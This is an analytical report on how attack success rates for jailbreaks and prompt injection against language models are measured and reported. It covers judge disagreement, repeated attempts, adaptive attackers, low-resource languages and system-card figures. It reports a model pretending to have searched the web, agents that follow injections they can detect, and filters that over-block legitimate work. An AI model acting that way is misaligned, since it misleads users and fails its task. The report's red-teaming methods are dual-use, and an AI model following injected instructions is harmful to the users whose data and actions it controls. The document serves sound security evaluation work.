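Even a well-supported limit on the attack success rate allows many failures at scale. If outsiders sent the assistant a million malicious emails a year, a success rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 1,000 successful attacks. Ordinary sampling cannot reliably detect much rarer failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, point out that a catastrophic failure in one of every 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

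Some rare failures occur because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 tries each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge classified the answers, so some of the increase may come from its mistakes.

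Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from the altered version, and gave each harmful one a weight:

weight = chance of this answer from the original model ÷ chance of it from the altered model

If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average of these values across all sampled answers, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights, so a company that only rents a model through an online service can't use it.

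Other methods look for inputs that are likely to cause failures, then correct the estimated failure rate for that selection. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates testing on inputs where a model is likely to fail, and reports precise estimates for error rates of 0.1% to 0.01%. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, work in stages and need only a model's answers. For example, they might find the most extreme 10% of responses, then the most extreme 10% among similar cases, and multiply the shares, so three such stages reach events with a probability of 0.1%. They tested for excessively long and repetitive answers, not for attacks, and used prompts generated by an artificial random process. They say the results should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

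### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that have not yet appeared in a test. They estimate each query's chance of producing the forbidden behaviour, which can be informative even if every answer in the test was safe. They then use the ten highest chances to study how the highest chance grows as the number of queries increases. On a suitable logarithmic scale, this growth often follows a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries.

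Suppose that one query in 10 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of success, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-thousand (10⁻³) chance. Making the query 100 times rarer halves the exponent, from −6 to −3. If the pattern continues, one query in 100,000 will have a chance of at least 10⁻¹·⁵, about 3%. Testers could therefore use 1,000 queries to estimate the risk from a much more dangerous query that is too rare to expect in a test of that size.

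Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the highest chance of a harmful output among 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts about chemical and biological misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the query-set sizes they tried, 34% of their forecasts for the worst query were too low. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer. The researchers also assumed that queries in use would come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers would not adapt.

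A later test showed that the forecast's accuracy depends heavily on the inputs. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each prompt by the chance that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

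They give two reasons forecasts can be too low. The pattern may bend upwards beyond the tested range, or the test may lack a rare and dangerous kind of input. In their example of the second, a model had to protect a password, and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No forecast based only on the common prompts could reliably predict how the model would respond to the rare ones.

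Angell and colleagues got better results predicting the worst case among unseen queries, but their test was easier. They randomly divided paraphrases of the same requests between the test set and the simulated deployment, so few of the unseen queries were likely to be of a new kind.

Developers can check such predictions after release. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, had new models answer the latest message in real conversations with older ones, then compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. For that model, the method was no more accurate than assuming its predecessor's rates would continue, although it did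 better where rates had changed substantially. The conversations were mostly ordinary use, so the results are weak evidence of how well anyone could predict deliberate attacks.

### Attackers do not sample at random

The main objection to all these calculations is that they treat the tested attacks as a random sample of the attacks that matter. Real attackers look for something that works and then reuse it. Suppose one in 200 emails in the company's pool succeeds every time and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.5%, but an attacker who finds one of the effective emails and reuses it succeeds every time. A random test of 299 emails has a 22% chance of missing all the effective ones.

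The objection is even stronger for attacks outside the pool. If the testers sent only emails and an attacker uses a calendar invitation, the test gives no upper bound on the attacker's chance of success. Kaur makes the same point mathematically, showing that all of a system's failures could lie in a region that the test almost never samples but real users or attackers almost always reach. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so it is hard to check how much the test inputs differ from real ones.

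Hiring experts who adapt their attacks makes the test more realistic but produces very few independent results. Kaur counts 100 emails from one expert as a single trial of an attack campaign, because each email depends on the ones before it. If three separate teams each run one campaign and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 63%. Three failures can still be persuasive if the teams' methods distinguish weak systems from strong ones, but showing this requires trying the same methods on a system with a known weakness.

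The objection defeats the claim that "attackers succeed less than 1% of the time", but not a narrower claim about a particular pool of attacks, which is useful if the organisation states its limits. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) states such limits when checking an evaluation method. It found no false alarms in 20 control cases and reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, against a tolerance of 20% set in advance. It adds that the result is no guarantee for kinds of case it did not include. Medicine has a similar practice, although patients, unlike attackers, are not trying to cause failures. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

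For the email assistant, a bounded claim might read: "We drew 299 goals at random from a list of 5,000. For each goal, we sent one fixed English email to the current version. None succeeded, so we are 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the goals on the list would succeed under these conditions. We did not test calendar invitations, other languages or attackers who adapt." A risk committee could act on this by, for example, switching off calendar access until someone has tested it.

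For very rare and severe outcomes, Kaur argues that organisations should stop relying on tests that find no failures. Even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure would shift the odds between a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and half that rate by less than a factor of two. Kaur recommends stating that testing cannot settle such a claim and naming the other evidence for it. For fraudulent payments, that evidence could be a fixed rule in the payment system that rejects any change of bank details from the assistant.

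## Experiments on how test design changes the result

Researchers have attacked the same models under different test conditions to measure how far the attack success rate moves when testers use another judge, allow more attempts or bring in better attackers. A confidence interval doesn't account for these changes, and many of the differences researchers found are far larger than the few percentage points of chance variation in a test of 200 goals.

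### The same answers, marked by different judges

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that sends a model a large stock of known attacks and counts how many succeed. Most of Garak's built-in judges (82%) follow fixed rules, such as searching an answer for phrases that usually signal a refusal. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category, and repeated each scan three times. A second judge, the language model Grok-4.1, then marked the same responses, about 23,000 in total, so any difference in the success rate came from the judge.

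The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the responses in six. In the worst category they disagreed on 97%.

To find out which judge was wrong when the two disagreed, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check each response from the 22 categories in several steps, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's own judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses, and Grok-4.1 agreed with it on 89%. For attacks that asked for malware, the figures were 21% and 95%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, not with a person. One of the researchers also labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

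The paper's best-known figure is that a reported rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. This is a calculated limit, not an observed change. Erez and colleagues took the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and the verifier disagreed, then added it to the measured rate to get the upper limit and subtracted it to get the lower one. If two judges disagree on 33 of 100 responses, their rates differ by 33 points only if every disagreement goes in the same direction. If 20 go one way and 13 the other, the rates differ by 7 points.

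The proposed remedy is to run two judges on the same saved responses and flag every category where they disagree on more than 5% of responses. An independent verifier then estimates which judge is more accurate in each flagged category, and testers replace the original judge only where the gain justifies the cost. Replacing the few worst judges raised Garak's overall accuracy from 72% to 82% and added $0.15 to a scan that cost about $15. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 judges replaced. Replacing them all cost $5.25 and lowered accuracy slightly, because the fixed rules worked better in four categories. A majority vote among three language models did no better than Grok-4.1 alone.

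Any company that already runs a scanner can afford to do this. The verifier is the weak point, because two language models can make the same mistake. Before relying on a rate, a company should have people label a sample from each flagged category. It would need those labels anyway to correct the rate for the judge's errors.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report even larger swings than Erez and colleagues' limit in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench and three judges. One method translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The method ranked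 first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the language model.

Reading the answers explained much of the gap. Of the 50 final answers from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English and contained neither a refusal nor any help.

No judge was strictest throughout, so a company can't protect itself by picking the strictest one. A method that wraps requests in fiction scored 0% with the classifier as judge and 37.3% with the language model as judge. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check their judges against independent human labels. It is also unclear whether all three judges were always given the same candidate answers when a method produced several, so this comparison is less controlled than the one on Garak.

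### More attempts at the same goal

Chouldechova and colleagues measured the effect of repeating harmful requests without a jailbreak. They reran Huang and colleagues' experiment, giving two sizes of Llama 2 100 unaltered harmful requests. They collected 49 answers to each request under each of 49 combinations of settings, or about 240,000 answers per model. The success rate stayed near 20% under most settings when they counted one answer per request. It was higher when they counted a request as achieved if any of the 49 answers succeeded, and it then rose with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is.

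The individual requests show why the two rates behaved differently. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others rose from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-answer average, but small chances add up quickly for an attacker who tries 49 times. A company that tested one attempt per goal before and after raising the temperature might see no change, even though the product had become much easier to break with repeated attempts.

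The researchers then tested Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts, which had a reported success rate of 31% on Llama 2 7B when each was submitted once. With 50 plain repeats at a very high temperature, the rate reached 83%. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The judges differed, so these rates aren't directly comparable, and some of the 160 prompts ask for nothing forbidden, so the 83% isn't a rate of dangerous answers. The result does show that a test allowing many attempts needs a baseline with the same number of unaltered requests, to separate the effect of the attack from the effect of repetition.

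Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. Llama 2 7B refused all 50 requests when each was sent once. After 100 repeats, the share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. A rough manual review found 42%, so repetition had a real effect, but less than half as large as the most lenient judge's results suggested.

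The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts allowed, as Feng and colleagues found for two attacks. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 published jailbreak methods on five models, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Each method could make up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Each answer the model generated counted as one call, even if the attacker requested several at once, and an attack stopped at its first success.

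On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks planned by another AI model achieved 60.5% of goals after five calls, compared with 43.5% for a method that makes random changes to the wording. After 100 calls, the random method was ahead, with 96.0% compared with 91.5%.

Sophisticated methods had no general advantage when every method was allowed the same number of calls. One set of eight hand-written templates achieved 90.7% of goals on average across the five models, a higher average than six of the seven methods that use an attacking AI model. The seventh averaged 98.7% and needed only about four calls per goal, but it made many more calls to the attacking model to prepare them.

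He and colleagues report calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own model because the two matter to different people. A provider can see and limit calls to the target, and can close the attacker's account in response. Calls to the attacker's own model cost the attacker money, but the provider never sees them. A company that plans to rely on blocking accounts after repeated failures should check how often an attack succeeds within its first few calls. The most useful record is a curve of the success rate against the number of calls, which some developers now publish.

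Attack methods also have settings, such as the wording of a template or the length of a conversation. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested one method in nine configurations on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using 100 requests. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, but different configurations succeeded on different requests, and together they reached 88%. A second method, tested in 36 configurations, reached 81% with its best configuration, 16% on average and 100% with all configurations combined.

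A tester who used only one configuration of that second method could have reported anything from 0% to 81% for the same model. Maple and colleagues want testers to publish the best, average and combined results. The combined result allows an attacker up to 36 tries at each goal instead of one, so some of the increase may come from repetition. Running the best configuration 36 times would show how much.

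### Attackers who adapt

Most tests of defences replay attacks that were already known when the defence was built. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence again with adaptive attacks and large amounts of computing power. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

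Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on the user's task by marking or repeating the trusted instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Three of four separate filters let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

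One defence relied on a check hidden from the attacker. Attackers who did not know about the check succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy helped a little here, but not enough for a defender to depend on it.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people, who together found successful attacks in every scenario. An automated search succeeded in 69% of a subset of the scenarios. This compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't mean that a typical expert would beat the program.

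Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, so lenient judges don't explain the results. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and often kept the original paper's own test, so the numbers can't be used to rank the defences. The retests also involved a different kind of attacker from the original papers. A rate of 96% means that a determined attacker with time and computing power will probably get through, while the original 2% applies to someone who copies old attacks. Both kinds of attacker exist, and the team agrees that filters are useful against the unsophisticated kind. A supplier that advertises 2% without naming the attacker invites customers to assume the figure covers both.

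*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in much newer models. The team, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, tested agents that read web pages and act for a user. Most of the injections came from real websites, where the team had found 32,187 usable examples in about a year. This partly addresses the lack of large collections of real attacks that Kaur had pointed out, although the team could collect only what its classifier and search patterns flagged.

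The agents worked through 1,024 tasks in a closed environment with invented private data. The testers defined success before each attack, and a program then checked the agent's answer and any changes the agent had made. When the testers replayed the injections unchanged, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When an automated attacker could revise a failed injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate was 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 78.81% to 95.41% for five other models.

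The adapted rates reflect both the attacker's revisions and the 64 attempts, which would help even without revision. To measure the two effects separately, testers would also have to replay the unchanged injection 64 times. For a buyer, the spread between models matters more than its cause. The seven models were within four points of each other in the fixed test but spanned 65 points in the adaptive test. A buyer who had seen only the fixed results might have thought that the choice of model hardly mattered.

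Chen and colleagues also asked models whether a page contained an injection. Some models recognised an injection when asked but still followed it while carrying out a task, so a good detection score doesn't establish resistance. Even GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that was best at detection, wrongly flagged about one harmless page in seven. A filter can achieve a low attack success rate by blocking a lot of legitimate work, and the rate doesn't show this.

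### Language and surrounding software

A system tested only in English may behave differently in other languages, and older research suggested that the difference was huge. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of harmful requests in Kiswahili. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested seven later commercial models with requests from the same collection, in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Translation alone now had little effect, and only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). Only 47 prompts passed the strict checks on translation quality, so small differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

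Language mattered more in longer conversations. Marx and Dunaiski replayed machine translations of 55 conversations that had previously worked as jailbreaks. Averaged over the seven models, 72.7% succeeded in English and 45.7% in isiXhosa. The models also produced more irrelevant or nonsensical answers in isiXhosa, so the lower figure is not evidence of better protection. An attacker with better translations might well have succeeded more often.

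Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The average rate across languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. The English rate also rose, from 72.7% to 88.1%, with nothing to translate, which casts doubt on Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor. A good part of the increase probably came from the speakers adapting to the replies. The speakers used only three of the seven models, so the two averages don't cover the same systems.

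Success rates varied widely between testers, from 29% to 79% among the isiZulu speakers, and only one person tested in Kiswahili. A company that hires one tester per language will measure that person's skill as much as the system's resistance.

The software around a model can also change results, and not always for the worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) put six leading models through four safety tests, once directly and once inside each of three kinds of software that organise a model's work. The study covered 60,112 scored answers, and Gringras registered the plan publicly before collecting the data. With two of the three kinds, the average share of safe answers stayed within two percentage points of the direct result. The third lowered the share by 7.3 points. It splits a task into parts, gives each part to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. When splitting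 up a question, it often dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered a different question from the one in the test.

Averages hid large differences between models. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, the task-splitting software lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A deployer therefore can't estimate how a model will score with its own software by subtracting a fixed amount from the provider's result for the model alone.

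Gringras tested bias, flattery, truthfulness and excessive refusal, but not resistance to attack. Each kind of software came with its own internal prompts, so the experiment can't separate the prompts' effect from the software's. The only tools were a calculator, a text search and a notepad. A separate test is needed to measure how much an attack success rate changes once an assistant can send email or edit records.

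### Settings that make a number reproducible

Published attack success rates can be reproduced closely on average. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds attacks from published papers and reruns them. Across 30 attacks, the new rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones. Individual results were up to 16 points lower or 20 points higher, so any one rate may still have a sizeable error.

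For someone else to reproduce a rate, the testers need to state:

- **System:** the exact model version, system prompt, filters, tools, permissions and temperature, and any software that splits up or rewrites requests.
- **Goals:** the full list or a protected copy, the way the testers chose it, and the languages they used.
- **Attacker:** what the attacker knew about the defences, what feedback came back after a failure, and whether the attacks were fixed or adapted to this system. For human testers, this includes how many there were and how experienced they were.
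- **Attempts:** the maximum number of answers per goal, the rule for stopping, the number of parallel searches, and the calls to the attacker's own models.
- **Configurations:** every version of each attack that the testers tried, including those that failed.
- **Judge:** its version, instructions and threshold, which answers it saw, and its error rates against human labels for each kind of attack.
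- **Counting rule:** whether the rate refers to attempts or goals, and how several attempts become one verdict.
- **Baselines:** the result for unaltered requests with the same number of attempts, and how often the defences blocked legitimate work.
- **Variation:** the results of complete repeat runs.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend most of these items. They also advise that the final judge be a different model from the one that guided the attack, because an attack tuned to one judge's scoring will score well with that judge. They disclose that in their own study, the same model did both jobs for some attacks.

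Even when a report gives all these details, its success rate applies only to the model that the testers attacked. Much of the research on repetition and judges used Llama 2, Vicuna or other small open models, which anyone can run thousands of times at little cost. The fall in harmful answers to Kiswahili requests suggests that success rates from those models are a poor guide to current products. Rankings of attacks also transfer poorly between models. In He and colleagues' comparison, one method achieved 96% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B and none on one of OpenAI's open models.

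The warnings about test design have held up better. Erez and colleagues found that how much judges disagreed depended mainly on the type of attack and was similar for GPT-5-mini and the two other models. The gap between fixed and adapted attacks appeared with the defences of 2025 and again with the browsing agents of 2026. The effect of repetition is harder to apply to commercial services, which can slow down or block someone who asks the same forbidden question 100 times.

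A company can measure these effects on its own system without repeating a whole study. For the email assistant, it could test 20 of the 200 goals with one attempt and then with 50, and have two judges and a person mark the same answers. It could also give a specialist a few days to adapt the emails that failed. Twenty goals are too few for a precise rate, but enough to show whether the original 6% depends heavily on the judge, the number of attempts or the attacker.

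## What developers and security vendors publish

A company that wants to know how well its email assistant resists attack can find published results before running its own tests. The developer of the underlying model usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Security testing vendors also publish results for many of the same models. Few deployers could afford testing on this scale. But a developer writes a system card to support a release, and a vendor's report also advertises its product, so an auditor has to work out which figures apply to the system in use.

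### What a hundred attempts revealed about Claude Opus 4.5

The results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 show why the attempt budget matters. Prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, the rates would have risen faster:

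1 − 0.953^10 = 0.38, or 38% after ten attempts

1 − 0.953^100 = 0.99, or 99% after a hundred

The slower rise suggests that some goals were much harder to achieve than others. If 37% of the goals were impossible to achieve and each attempt at the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success, the rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which fits all three figures. Other patterns might fit as well, and three figures aren't enough to tell whether the resistant goals would have been achieved after a thousand attempts.

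Results also depend on where the model works. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that the next model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 successes in 14 scenarios. If the test was that small, the safeguards made a difference in only three scenarios.

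### Two tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes two tests of indirect injection that give very different impressions of the model. The security company Gray Swan ran the first test, using a benchmark it built with government institutes and model developers. For the benchmark's 37 scenarios, Gray Swan selected 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions, all of which had worked on several models. The attacks succeeded against Fable 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen.

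These low rates are based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. The 95% interval for the rate per run is about 0.03% to 0.16%, and it should be wider because many of the attacks share a scenario. Contestants also wrote the attacks for other models. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse, so it leaves them out of the comparison. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means the 1.0% rate doesn't cover attacks developed directly against Fable 5.1, which might succeed more often.

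Fable 5.1's result includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 has classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about biology or hacking, and when one blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in 23% of the runs, and in about half of those involving coding. Including these answers is reasonable, because users of Anthropic's products also get Opus 4.8's answers when a request is blocked. A deployer should check whether its own product makes the same substitution.

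Anthropic concludes that the substitution doesn't weaken resistance on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded at similar rates, once in 1,653 runs against the older model and four times in 5,471 against Fable 5.1. But a single success is too few to estimate the older model's rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as 0.34%, nearly five times the rate measured for Fable 5.1. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes every successful attack in the card's tests to the older model. That is wrong for this benchmark, where four of the five successes were against Fable 5.1, so auditors should take figures from the card and not from commentary on it.

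The second test used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan also built. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the new models. The card reports the results with and without "probes", which inspect incoming material for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

| Model, with extended thinking | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Shade, share of attempts | Shade, scenarios achieved | Shade, scenarios achieved with probes on |
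|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best on the benchmark, and the card's summary calls it Anthropic's most robust model on that test. In the Shade test, Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Fable 5.1 on every measure, and attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in only 7 of 40 scenarios without probes. A company that read only the summary would probably choose a different model for a coding tool than one that also read the Shade results.

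Anthropic calls the threat model in the Shade test deliberately permissive, because real attackers don't know the exact target and risk detection if they keep trying. But the test's attacker had trained against earlier models and did not adapt to Fable 5.1, which made it weaker in that respect than a determined human. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, redesigned their attacks for each defence they tested. The Shade result is therefore neither a worst case nor a forecast of what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

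The table of Shade results gives no confidence intervals, and with 40 scenarios they would be wide. The result for Fable 5.1 with probes, 18 of 40 (45%), has an interval of about 31% to 60%. Without extended thinking, attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 4 scenarios with the probes off and 7 with them on. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the difference is probably due to chance.

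The card also reports tests of harmful user requests made without a jailbreak. The model refused 90.3% of malicious requests in Anthropic's coding tool, based on 61 prompts run ten times each, and 85.71% of 112 harmful computer tasks. Opus 5 refused fewer of the coding requests (83.6%) but more of the computer tasks (93.75%). Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. The tests provide a useful baseline, but they don't measure how the model responds when someone tries to persuade it to comply.

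### The same model, with different figures

A published rate can go out of date even when the model stays the same. In July 2026, The Decoder reported Anthropic's results for 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. By September, the figures were 4.8% and 6.5%. The benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between, so the increase doesn't show that either model had become weaker.

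The change in the coding results was much larger. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the June card for Fable 5, lists a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections with 200 attempts per scenario. The September card gives 9.70% for the same model and number of attempts, about 24 times as high. Gray Swan may have used a stronger attacker or different scenarios, and the September tests also included the substitute model for the first time. A company that copied 0.41% into its risk file in June would have had no warning that a later test would find a much higher rate.

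Developers also correct their system cards. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking because the default setting had changed. The September card corrects this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists corrections dated two days after publication. Publishing corrections is good practice, but it means an auditor who cites a card needs to keep a dated copy of the version the company relied on.

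Some headlines overstate test results. The URL of The Decoder's July story suggests that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, because no attacks succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. The September card describes browser attacks that its testers developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and that still work on newer models without additional safeguards.

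Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The new model has its own card, which includes a section on prompt injection, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The September results therefore describe the previous version, and a company that has upgraded can't use them as evidence about its current product.

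### OpenAI's and Google's results

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks and prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give a success rate, an attempt budget or the method used to judge attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection, so it is the better document for an auditor to ask about.

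In another account of the same release, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. That share isn't quite an attack success rate, because a model can answer without giving real help. An attacker would also have to get past the classifiers OpenAI places around the model and its later checks for misuse.

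OpenAI has published success rates for prompt injection attacks on its models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacking model, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic warns that they are not the probability of a real breach. If OpenAI also trained its models against GPT-Red, they may resist that attacker better than an unfamiliar one.

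OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has a section on prompt injection for the newer Sol model. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports scores of 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. About 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones therefore succeeded, so indirect attacks worked hundreds of times as often. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an assistant that reads email from strangers. If that rate is per attempt, ten independent attempts at each goal could succeed against anywhere from 2.9% to about 25% of goals, depending on how evenly the successes are spread across them.

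OpenAI's older card for GPT-5.2 shows how the choice of prompts and judge affects a score. OpenAI removed jailbreak prompts that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. This makes it easier to tell good models apart, but it changes what the score means. If OpenAI had removed 200 of 300 prompts, 12 unsafe answers would be 12% of the remaining prompts but only 4% of the original set. One variant of GPT-5.2 scored lower than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the automated grader and the rest to a real decline on prompts about illegal activities. Readers can't tell how much each contributed without the grader's error rates.

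The more recent GPT-6.2 has been available since 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that it changed when both models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. To its credit, OpenAI includes this in the card's opening summary. Results from before and after the change therefore apply to different systems under the same product name. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers an outside test, found a similar difference between an early version and its replacement.

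Google has published less that an auditor could use. VentureBeat found no absolute attack success rates in the card for Gemini 3. Anthropic's September card reports that attacks on a later Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. That was the lowest rate for any model from outside Anthropic, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. However, Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also competes with these developers, although Gray Swan ran the test.

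### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark that many developers use should make comparison easier. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 0.5 of its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. The benchmark scores a system's safety on plain hazardous prompts and again when the prompts include a jailbreak. MLCommons calls the difference the "resilience gap". The gap separates the effect of the attack from poor behaviour that was already there, but it is misleading on its own, so a buyer needs both scores. For example, a system that falls from 95% safe answers to 80% has a gap of 15 points, while one that falls from 70% to 62% has a gap of only 8, although it is less safe both with and without an attack.

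In November 2026, Scale, a company that sells red teaming, published a newer comparison, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026). The paper reports a test of six models with 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight kinds of hacking and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged the answers, counting an answer as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gave violating answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model did so on under 16%, and the best two on under 1%.

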